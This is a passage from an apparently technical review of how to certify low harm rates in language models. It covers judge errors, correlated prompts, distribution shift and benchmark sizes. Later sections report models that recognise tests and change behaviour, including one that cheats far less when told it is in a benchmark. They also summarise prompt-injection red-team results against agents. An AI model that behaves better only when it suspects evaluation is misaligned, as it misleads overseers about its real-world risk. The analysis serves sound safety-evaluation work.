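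Splitting usually scored better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and recombination scored better when underestimates counted for much more. Overestimating may be the safer error for a safety decision, but a tendency to overestimate doesn't guarantee that the estimate is too high for every model. Parulekar and Liu describe splitting as a method of estimation, not certification.

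### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

A developer who can test only thousands of prompts may want to know what will happen with millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each test prompt's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour and uses the highest of those chances to forecast the risk at deployment scale. Angell and colleagues explain that measuring each chance by repeated sampling took too much compute, so Jones and colleagues substituted the probability of a specific hand-written reply. Estimates from a less safe copy of the model, which take less compute than repeated sampling, could replace that substitute.

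The forecast starts from a simple formula. If a share F of prompts have a chance of harm of at most τ, then n new prompts include at least one above τ with probability

1 − F^n.

If 1% of prompts fail more than one time in ten, a batch of 100 new prompts has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. The share of prompts that fail more often than a given rate is hard to estimate when no tested prompt has reached that rate.

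Extreme value theory lets a forecaster fit a simple curve to the highest observed values and extend it beyond them. This works when the distribution of a sample's maximum, after rescaling, settles into a stable shape as the sample grows. That shape must then belong to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and ten of them have a chance of harm above one in 10,000. The developer fits a power law, in which prompts that are 100 times rarer have a chance of harm ten times as high. A million prompts should contain about one that is 10,000 times rarer than the top 1%, and its forecast chance of harm is 100 times one in 10,000, or 1%. But the fit uses only ten values, so its exponent has a standard error of about 32%. Changing the exponent by one standard error either way gives a forecast of 0.2% or 4%, and changing it by two gives 0.05%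 or 18%. The power law must also fail for sufficiently rare prompts, because no chance can exceed 100%.

The forecast can be further off if the most dangerous prompts do not follow the same curve as the rest. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of including none of these prompts, and the fitted curve will then be the same as if the phrase had no effect. A million prompts in deployment would include about 100 with the phrase, causing about 50 failures that the forecast leaves out.

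This is the two-model argument again, with prompts in place of replies. It applies to any extrapolation method, even if the exact chance of harm is known for every tested prompt. At 95% confidence, a test of 1,000 prompts can rule out an unknown kind of dangerous prompt only if that kind makes up more than about one in 334 prompts in real use. A forecast for a million prompts must assume that whatever the test missed follows the same pattern as what it found.

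Angell and colleagues tested a forecast of this sort without fitting a curve. They estimated F from a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and found that the estimate predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. The test was fairly easy because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and, with 25 versions of each request, almost every request had versions in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict a model's responses to new wordings of known requests, which is much easier than predicting its responses to new kinds of request.

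### Relying on a prior belief

The usual prior for a Bayesian certificate is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose average is a/(a + b). Updating it with test results is simple because each failure adds 1 to a and each clean test adds 1 to b. When a = 1, the probability that the failure rate exceeds the tolerance after n clean tests is

(1 − p0)^(b + n).

A prior with a = 1 therefore has the same effect as b clean tests that nobody has run. The next table shows how many real tests the tester needs to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The last column gives the chance that a model just above the tolerance passes them all.

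| Prior | Average failure rate under the prior | Clean tests needed | Chance that a bad model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all rates equally likely | 1 in 2 | 2,994 | 5% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 2 | About 1,920 | 15% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,996 | 14% |
| Beta(1, 1,999) | 1 in 2,000 | 996 | 37% |
| Beta(1, 9,999) | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 100% |

A tester who considers all failure rates equally likely needs almost as many tests as the zero-failure rule requires. Any further savings come from a prior that favors low failure rates, which also makes a bad model more likely to pass. If that prior is strong enough, the tester would issue the certificate without running the model.

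At much lower tolerances, the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. For example, if the tolerance is one failure in a million uses, a model that fails at exactly that rate will pass 3,000 tests without a failure 99.7% of the time. A model that never fails will always pass, so 3,000 clean tests barely help to distinguish the two.

| Prior | Average failure rate under the prior | Probability of exceeding one in a million, before testing | After 3,000 clean tests |
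|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 2 | 99.9999% | 99.7% |
| Beta(1, 999,999) | 1 in a million | 36.8% | 36.7% |
| Beta(0.01, 9,999) | 1 in a million | 4.0% | 3.7% |

The two lower priors have the same average, but only one leads to a certificate at 95%. They differ in how they spread probability over rates far below one in a million, and 3,000 tests provide almost no evidence about which spread is right.

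Giving some probability to a perfect model reduces the number of tests needed even further. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that the model never fails, and otherwise considers all failure rates equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the model can fail at all is 1/(n + 2). Eighteen clean tests bring this down to 5%, so the tester could claim with 95% probability that the failure rate is below one in a billion, or any other tolerance. But a model that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass all 18 tests 98% of the time.

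These calculations are correct, but a Bayesian certificate is right 95% of the time if the models that developers submit have failure rates that follow the prior. A regulator could try to check this against earlier models. To show with 95% confidence that at most one model in 20 exceeds the tolerance, the regulator would need 59 comparable models, all known to be within it. Testing each of the 59 would take as many tests as the prior was supposed to save, unless long use had already revealed their failure rates. The next model would also have to resemble them, which is doubtful if its developer has changed how it is trained.

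## Errors that more samples do not remove

A run of 2,995 clean tests certifies a failure rate of one in 1,000 only if the tests are independent draws from real use and the judge labels every output correctly. If the judge misses some harmful outputs, or if the prompts are variations on a few templates, the same tests support only a weaker claim. More tests can make up the difference if the tester knows how large these problems are, but they can't correct for an unknown rate of false alarms. And if the test inputs differ from real use in unknown ways, a clean run puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

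### Harmful outputs that the judge misses

Suppose the judge catches a share s of harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one. A model with failure rate p then produces flagged outputs at rate sp, so n tests produce no flags with probability (1 − sp)^n. The tester needs about 1/s times as many tests as with a perfect judge. With s = 0.8 and a tolerance of one in 1,000, that is 3,744 instead of 2,995. The tester can use a lower limit on s to calculate how much missed harm widens the bound.

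Finding that limit requires a set of harmful outputs with trustworthy labels. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 replies to a jailbreak attack. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the replies harmful. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of them, the HarmBench benchmark's classifier caught 27, and OpenAI's moderation tool caught 13.

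A result of 45 out of 48 comes from too small a sample to justify setting s to 94%. The tester can split alpha, using 2.5% for the estimate of s and 2.5% for the test itself. The lower limit on s is then 83%, and certification requires about 4,450 clean tests.

The limit also has to hold for the kinds of harm that the tested model would produce. Of the 35 harmful replies that OpenAI's tool missed, 23 answered requests for misinformation, which is not one of the tool's categories. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) examined a grader that missed 76 of 146 harmful responses, and 63 of those 76 had an educational or explanatory framing. If a model's harmful outputs all took a form that the judge never flags, s would be zero, no test would detect a failure, and the certificate would be invalid. An average s measured on other models' outputs can't rule this out.

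### Harmless outputs that the judge flags

Most judges also raise false alarms. If the judge flags a share f of harmless outputs, then

share flagged = f + (s − f)p.

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges, with s and f estimated from human labels. The grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* flagged 303 of 5,000 decisions, or 6.1%, although only 2.9% of the 5,000 were harmful. It caught 47.9% of the harmful ones and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones, so the correction gives (6.1 − 4.8)/(47.9 − 4.8), or about 3%. If one output in 1,000 were harmful, the same grader would still flag 4.8% of outputs, and 99% of those flags would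 be false.

False alarm rates vary widely between judges. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with AI companions, and they wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a safety method for models that take audio input, compared its judge with human annotators on 500 replies. The judge missed few harmful replies but flagged 14% of the harmless ones.

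The next table shows what such errors would mean for a tolerance of one in 1,000, taking each measured share as exact. The last column applies the measured false-alarm rate to a flawless model, though the rate in ordinary traffic may differ.

| Judge | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged | Tests needed if every flag proves false | False alarms in that many tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
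| Llama Guard 3 (Wan and colleagues) | 3 of 48 | 20 of 992 | 3,194 | 64 |
| HarmBench classifier (Wan and colleagues) | 21 of 48 | 6 of 992 | 5,325 | 32 |
| OpenAI moderation tool (Wan and colleagues) | 35 of 48 | 45 of 992 | 11,060 | 502 |
| Grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 76 of 146 | 233 of 4,854 | 6,247 | 300 |
| Judge in *SARSteer* | 3 of 186 | 43 of 314 | 3,044 | 417 |

With any of these judges, a flawless model would almost certainly fail a rule that allows no flags. The tester could instead allow for the expected false alarms, but that takes far more tests. Suppose s is 0.8 and f is exactly 1%. The judge then flags 1% of a flawless model's outputs and 1.079% of the outputs of a model at the tolerance. Telling the two models apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 178,000 tests.

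Even that isn't enough if the tester doesn't know f exactly. Suppose f lies somewhere between 0.9% and 1.1%, and the judge flags exactly 1% of a million outputs. The estimated failure rate is zero if f is 1%, but about 1 in 790 if f is 0.9%. Testing another million outputs would measure the flagged share more precisely, but would not show which value of f is right. An error in f shifts the estimated failure rate by about that error divided by s − f, however many outputs are tested.

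The test that Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Noisy but Valid* takes this uncertainty into account. People label a small sample, which gives estimates of s and f, and the judge labels a much larger one. For a 5% false certification probability, the tester certifies the model only if the share flagged in the large sample is below

f + (s − f)p0 − 1.645 √( v/n + p0² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p0)² f(1 − f)/n₀ ).

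Here n is the number of outputs the judge labels, and v is the variance of one label for a model whose failure rate equals the tolerance. People labelled n₁ outputs harmful and n₀ harmless. Only the first term under the root shrinks as the judge labels more outputs.

The last term is the problem when failures are rare. With s = 0.8, f = 1% and 1,000 human-labelled harmless outputs, a flawless model has an even chance of being certified only if the tolerance is at least about 0.66%, no matter how many outputs the judge labels. Lowering that tolerance to 0.1% would take about 43,000 human labels. Without the judge, people could instead read 2,995 outputs.

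Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when their method beats human labels alone. If the tolerance is one failure in 1,000, the model fails half that often, and the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs, then the judge must flag fewer than about one in 4,400 harmless outputs. Every judge in the table flags far more than that. The method does better when failures are common, and the paper's simulations use a tolerance of 25%. The method also relies on a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues warn may be inaccurate for rare failures.

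The Rogan–Gladen correction also becomes unstable when s − f is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. It gives a negative failure rate whenever the share of samples the judge flags is smaller than f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to measure how often reviewers make similar points, sets negative results to zero. That may be reasonable for an estimate, but a certificate needs an upper limit on the failure rate, which an estimate of zero does not provide.

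*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the known defects and, on one set of conversations, flagged nothing. The paper concludes that no correction can recover the true rate from a judge that flags nothing. A tester can still put an upper bound on that rate if they have a lower limit on s, the share of failures the judge catches. With s = 0.2, certifying a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 takes 14,978 tests without a flag.

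The easiest remedy for false alarms is to have people check every flagged output. With f = 1%, a run of 3,744 tests on a flawless model produces about 37 flags. If people read those 37 and correctly find them all harmless, the false alarms don't affect the certificate. Missed harm is harder to check this way, because any misses would be among the roughly 3,700 outputs that the judge passed.

Rechecking takes more work when a red team uses a judge to guide its search. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful during attacks on four models, and rated 5,205 of them (78%) harmless. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful, so it finds replies that the judge has misjudged as well as harmful ones.

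Some disagreements between judges are about what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues found that an attack succeeded 4.6% of the time when they counted replies that a judge scored 3 or higher on a five-point scale, but 1.3% when they counted only replies with the top score. These are different failure rates, so whoever issues a certificate has to state which one it covers.

### Prompts that share a template

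A tester who writes 100 templates and rewords each one 30 times has 3,000 prompts, but not 3,000 independent trials. If the model refuses one version of a request for a phishing email, it will probably refuse many of the others too. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. It is 0 if one result gives no information about the other, and 1 if the two always agree. With m prompts per template, each result varies together with m − 1 others, so the variance of the observed failure rate increases by a factor of

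1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective number of tests:

| Correlation, ρ | Design effect for m = 30 | Effective tests out of 3,000 | 95% upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3.0% |

Correlation between results from the same template widens the bound, and writing more paraphrases of the same templates barely helps. With 100 templates and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of tests can never exceed 1,000. Adding new templates does help. With ten prompts per template and the same correlation, the design effect is 1.9, so certifying a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 5,690 prompts from 569 templates.

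Kaur points out that the design effect is an approximation here, because it describes the variance and not the chance of a clean run. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. For ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, that model requires 429 templates, or 4,290 prompts. The design effect requires more prompts than this, so it is cautious in this case.

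A tester can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because every result is the same. Resampling whole clusters of related items, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does, doesn't help, because every resample of a clean run is also clean. The tester has to either take ρ from models that did fail and assume that the new model's failures cluster no more tightly, or set ρ to 1 and count only templates. Counting only templates is often too pessimistic, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer.

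Independent draws from real traffic don't have this problem, even if many users send nearly identical prompts, because each draw is still a separate trial. The problem comes back if the tester takes ten turns from each conversation, or samples several replies to each prompt, as Anthropic did when testing Claude 2.

### Test inputs that differ from real use

To turn a clean run on test inputs into a claim about deployment, the tester needs a link between the two distributions. One possible link is a limit on how much more common any kind of input is in deployment than in testing. If no set of inputs is more than c times as likely in deployment, this also holds for the inputs on which the model fails, so

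failure rate in deployment ≤ c × failure rate in testing.

To certify a tolerance of p0 in deployment, the tester must therefore certify p0/c on the test distribution. With c = 10 and a tolerance of one in 1,000, that takes 29,956 clean tests instead of 2,995. No analysis of the same tests can do much better, because the model might fail only on inputs that are ten times as common in deployment as in testing.

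These corrections multiply. If the judge also catches only 80% of harmful outputs, the number of samples needed rises to about 37,400. If the prompts also come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, it rises to about 71,000.

Drawing a tenth of the tests from real use, as in defensive importance sampling, guarantees that c is at most 10. Otherwise, c is an assumption about every possible input, including those missing from the tester's data, and average similarity can't establish it. Kaur compared two harm benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and about 0.06 to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but not how many times more common a dangerous kind of request might be in deployment than in the benchmarks. Kaur adds that the comparison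 doesn't cover real attacks, which the benchmarks may resemble more closely.

Testers can also link test results to real use by limiting the share of real use that the tests leave out. If 1% of use involves a feature that no test covers, the model might fail every time on that 1%. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises by one percentage point, and the tester cannot certify a tolerance of one in 1,000 until the tests cover the feature.

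Replaying real conversations with the new model brings the test distribution much closer to deployment. Outside researchers usually cannot access a company's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting misbehaviour forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic.

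Neither number can serve as c, because an average error does not bound the largest one. The forecast from private traffic was 21 times too low for the browser-as-calculator behaviour in GPT-5.4. Setting c to 21 would require about 62,900 clean tests and would still assume that no future gap is larger.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but 5.38% of real conversations.

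Suppose a model fails only on inputs it classifies as real use. By these figures, such inputs make up 94.6% of real traffic but as little as 1.1% of a traditional evaluation, so they can be 86 times as common in deployment. At that ratio, certifying a deployment failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 258,000 tests without a failure. If the model recognised every test, a clean run of any length would provide no evidence about deployment.

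*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise a test when asked, but not whether they act on it. It gave 12 models 746 transcripts and scored how well each model separated tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company.

The evidence is mixed on whether evaluations make models look safer or less safe than they are in real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more often, which inflated their safety scores. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, and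 found that all six models made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real use.

The purpose a model attributes to a test may matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the evaluation's true objective or a false one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. To check that the reasoning caused the difference, the researchers inserted 11 such statements into the model's reasoning, and 10 changed compliance in the expected direction.

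Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which the author calls very tentative, on a task where models often cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If every test had the same effect on Fable 5.2 as that line, its failure rate in real use would be about five times the rate measured in tests.

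Anthropic looks for this effect inside its models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. cheema objects that the card doesn't report whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. A tester needs to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a bound on the failure rate.

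The alternative is to make tests harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified them as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for live traffic. Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because the results of their actions depend on files and services that may have changed. The researchers had another model simulate those results, then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids. When the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and other records, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

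Traces of the older model may remain in replayed conversations. Li and colleagues found that a model's judgement of whether a conversation was a test depended partly on which model had written the replies, and that regenerating up to the last nine messages did not remove this effect. Simulations that are nearly perfectly realistic on average can also still miss rare features of real conversations. If one real conversation in 1,000 contained something that no simulation reproduced, GPT-5.4's score on the pairs would hardly change, but a model that failed only in those conversations would pass every simulated test and still fail once in 1,000 real uses.

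## What published evaluations are large enough to show

Public safety benchmarks contain between a few hundred and about two thousand prompts. Most are large enough to certify a failure rate below one in 100 if the model never fails, but none is large enough to certify a rate below one in 1,000. Red-team competitions collect far more attempts, but participants choose attempts they expect to work, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use. Developers can certify much lower rates by sampling their own traffic after release, if their judge is accurate enough and they can accept the harm that occurs while they collect the data.

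### Eight test suites

Kaur audited eight widely used test suites, using only the number of prompts in each and assuming the same failure rates for all. The table shows five of the suites. Its last two columns treat the prompts as independent draws.

| Suite | What it tests | Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean run | Chance that a model failing once in 1,000 uses passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
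| XSTest | Refusal of safe requests | 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 400 | 0.75% | 67% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | Multiple-choice safety questions | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to certify a failure rate of one in 100 with a 5% false certification probability. The largest, a subset of SafetyBench, has far fewer than the 2,995 needed for one in 1,000. It also consists of multiple-choice questions, which don't test for harmful output, and its makers removed items with highly sensitive keywords. A clean run on XSTest would show only that the model answers safe requests. Kaur compares such different suites because developers cite all of them to support the same kind of claim about deployment.

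Kaur then lists how many prompts a clean run needs for each claim a developer might make:

| Claim after a clean run | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some upper bound at 95% confidence | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| Odds move towards the safer model by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification probability below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
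| Odds move by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds move by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The rows about odds compare a model that fails at the rate in the column heading with one that fails half as often. AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to support every claim in the first column except the last. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses, they support only an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. Kaur argues that a developer should report that bound instead of saying that testing found no harmful outputs.

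Kaur assumes that a benchmark can feasibly contain at most 100,000 prompts. For failure rates below about one in 72,000, running that many prompts without a failure would less than double the odds in favour of the safer model. Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks for harms this rare and rely on other kinds of evidence.

How much a single failure matters also depends on the rate in question. Suppose we use AdvBench's 520 prompts to distinguish a model that fails once in 100 uses from one that fails once in 200. A run with no failures is about 14 times as likely from the better model. A run with one failure is still about seven times as likely from the better model, because the worse one would usually fail more often. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, a run with no failures is only 1.3 times as likely from the better model, and a run with one failure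 is about 1.5 times as likely from the worse model.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that published failure rates for leading models are too sparse to settle which assumed rates are right. The upper bounds are unaffected because they depend only on the number of prompts. But Kaur also calculates each suite's chance of detecting that a new model has halved a failure rate of one in 100. These chances range from 14.9% for XSTest to 59.3% for SafetyBench, and they would change with the assumed rate.

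### Claude 2 and the missing denominators

An outsider can calculate a bound only if the developer publishes the number of failures and the number of trials. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact values for both numbers. None of the documents reported how strongly the results of related prompts were correlated. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review doesn't cover the most recent disclosures.

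Exact counts can mislead if they count different things, such as prompts and responses. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that on four of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of them were harmful.

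If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the four prompts could have produced anywhere from four to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the 1,640 responses. Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment needs the rate per response. According to the card, one of the four prompts caused trouble in about half of its samples, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are correlated. Dividing the four prompts by the 1,640 responses would mix the two units and could understate the failure rate by up to a factor of five.

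### Recent tests with published counts

More recent documents make some of these calculations possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, gives counts for both passive and adaptive tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) report counts from public red-team competitions. The competition in the second paper received funding from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

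Most of these tests use prompt injection, in which the attacker tries to make an AI agent follow instructions hidden in material it reads. The table gives the 95% upper bound that each result would support if the trials were independent draws. Where possible, it also gives the bound with a larger unit counted as one trial.

| Test | How testers chose the inputs | Failures and trials | Upper bound | Larger unit | Upper bound |
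|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election requests (Anthropic) | Fixed list | 1 in 300 prompts | 1.6% | | |
| Stored attacks on agents (Anthropic) | Fixed list | 5 in 7,124 runs | 0.15% | | |
| Stored attacks on a browser agent (Anthropic) | Fixed list | 0 in 1,100 attempts | 0.27% | 0 in 110 scenarios | 2.7% |
| Attacks on a computer-use agent (Anthropic) | Adaptive | 2 in 2,800 attempts | 0.22% | 2 in 14 scenarios | 39% |
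| Two outside red teams (Anthropic) | Adaptive | 0 in about 13,200 requests | 0.02% | 0 in 2 campaigns | 78% |
| 2026 competition | Adaptive | 8,648 in 271,588 chats | 3.2% | | |
| 2025 competition | Adaptive | About 62,000 in 1.8 million attempts | 3.5% | All target behaviours | 100% |

The election test is passive. Its 300 prompts violate Anthropic's usage policy and follow patterns seen in real use. Anthropic says the model "declined nearly every violative prompt", which the count supports. The card reports 99.67% harmless responses, plus or minus 0.66 points, so the interval extends above 100%. The model passed all 300 prompts when given the instructions used on the Claude website. The card reports that result as 100% with no margin of error, although the exact upper bound on the failure rate is still 1%.

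The stored attacks on agents come from Gray Swan, a company that runs red-team competitions. It selected 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models and ran them on new models. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on this benchmark. The result compares models on the same attacks, so it is weaker evidence of how Fable 5.1 handles attacks designed for it. Anthropic notes that models contestants have attacked directly usually do worse on the benchmark, so it leaves them out.

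In 23% of the runs, a safety filter passed the request to an older model. The older model failed once in 1,653 runs, and Fable 5.1 failed four times in 5,471. Anthropic concludes from these counts that the handoff does not reduce robustness, but they are too small to show that. Even if every run were independent, the counts could not rule out, at 95% confidence, the older model failing about six times as often as Fable 5.1.

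For the browser test, red-teamers developed attacks against an earlier model, and Anthropic replayed them against Fable 5.1, ten times in each of 110 scenarios. With all safeguards on, none succeeded. But the ten attempts in a scenario are not independent. In the same test without safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded, all in ten scenarios, which implies a correlation of at least 0.19 between attempts in the same scenario. If the correlation is the same with safeguards on, the 1,100 attempts are equivalent to at most about 400 independent ones, and the upper bound on the success rate is at least 0.75%, not the 0.27% that 1,100 independent attempts would give.

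The computer-use result depends even more on the unit. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded twice, in two different scenarios. Anthropic reports that 0.07% of attempts succeeded and that the attacker succeeded at least once in 14% of scenarios.

Changing the attacker affects the measured success rate far more than adding attempts could. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, one version of Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1. A version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 56.87% in the same scenarios. With 8,000 attempts, sampling error on either figure would be about one percentage point or less if the attempts were independent. Anthropic treats the second figure as a stress test, not a forecast of real attacks, because real attackers cannot train on the exact scenarios.

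All the successful attacks in that second test worked on the older model, which answered about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests and resisted every attack. If those requests were independent draws, they would give an upper bound of 0.11% on its failure rate. But the safety filter decided which requests reached Fable 5.1, so the bound can't be applied to the requests it diverted.

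Two outside companies tested the same model's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts. Neither got the model to produce a working attack by itself. If each company's work counts as one campaign, two failed campaigns rule out only a per-campaign success rate above 78%. Anthropic doesn't convert the results into a failure rate, and says it does not expect its safeguards to be perfectly robust.

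Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaches, but Anthropic judged that its policy allowed the requests in all 11. In four of the sessions, the testers obtained a working exploit with the help of a second, less capable model. If those four were counted as failures, the upper bound based on Trajectory Labs' requests would rise from 0.05% to 0.14%, even assuming every request was an independent draw.

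In the 2026 competition, 464 participants could read the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit the chat for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 chats. Successful attacks made up 12.8% of submissions, or 3.2% of all chats. The 3.2% figure may be too low because participants may not have submitted every success. The 12.8% figure covers only the attacks they thought worth submitting. Neither figure estimates how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

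*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports successful attacks on all 22 models and for every target behaviour. The paper also uses the success rate to compare the models' robustness, but this comparison is valid only if attackers applied similar skill and effort to each model.

Rewards can affect the success rate too. In a one-week bug bounty that Anthropic reported in June 2026, expert red-teamers competed for prizes across 11 scenarios, and 0.19% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded. Each participant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model, so they had little reason to repeat an attack that worked, which may have kept the rate down. The upper bound also depends on the number of attempts. At the same 0.19% rate, two successes in 1,050 independent attempts would give an upper bound of 0.60%, while 20 in 10,500 would give 0.28%.

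### Sampling real traffic after release

After release, a developer can draw tests from the deployment distribution. Ten million randomly sampled conversations without a harmful output would put an upper bound of about three in ten million on the failure rate. A service that handles a million conversations a day would collect them in ten days. The 3,000 conversations needed for a tolerance of one in 1,000 would arrive in about four minutes.

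The developer learns the failure rate by letting failures happen. Certifying a low tolerance p0 takes about 3/p0 clean conversations, and a model exactly at that tolerance produces three harmful outputs on average over a run of that length. A worse model produces more unless someone checks the results as they arrive. If it fails once in 10,000 uses and nobody looks until the ten million conversations are complete, it will have produced about 1,000 harmful outputs. Releasing the model to a small share of users first would limit the damage, but the test is unacceptable at any amount of traffic for a harm where one case is too many.

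Developers have begun to publish rates from real traffic. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026 and had another model grade one response in each. The next table compares some of the measured rates with the forecasts from simulated deployment, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Measured in real use |
|---|---|---|
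| Stating facts the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Support for extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The rate for sexual content alone is above one in 1,000, so by this grader's definitions GPT-5.4 would not qualify for a certificate that at most one in 1,000 responses contains disallowed content. The rates for all 11 content categories add up to about one in 320 responses, though the overall rate would be somewhat lower if some responses fall into several categories. The chance that a whole conversation contains a failure could be higher, because many conversations have more than one response.

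Those rates cover behaviours that OpenAI already knew to look for. With 700,000 conversations, finding no case of a known behaviour would bound its rate at about four in a million. For unknown behaviours, the study's threshold is about one in 35,000, nearly seven times as high. Williams and colleagues assume their audit will detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appears at least ten times, and they divide the 5% error probability among up to ten new kinds. The audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4, but this result supports the threshold only if the assumption about detection is right. In earlier models, the method found the only known case.

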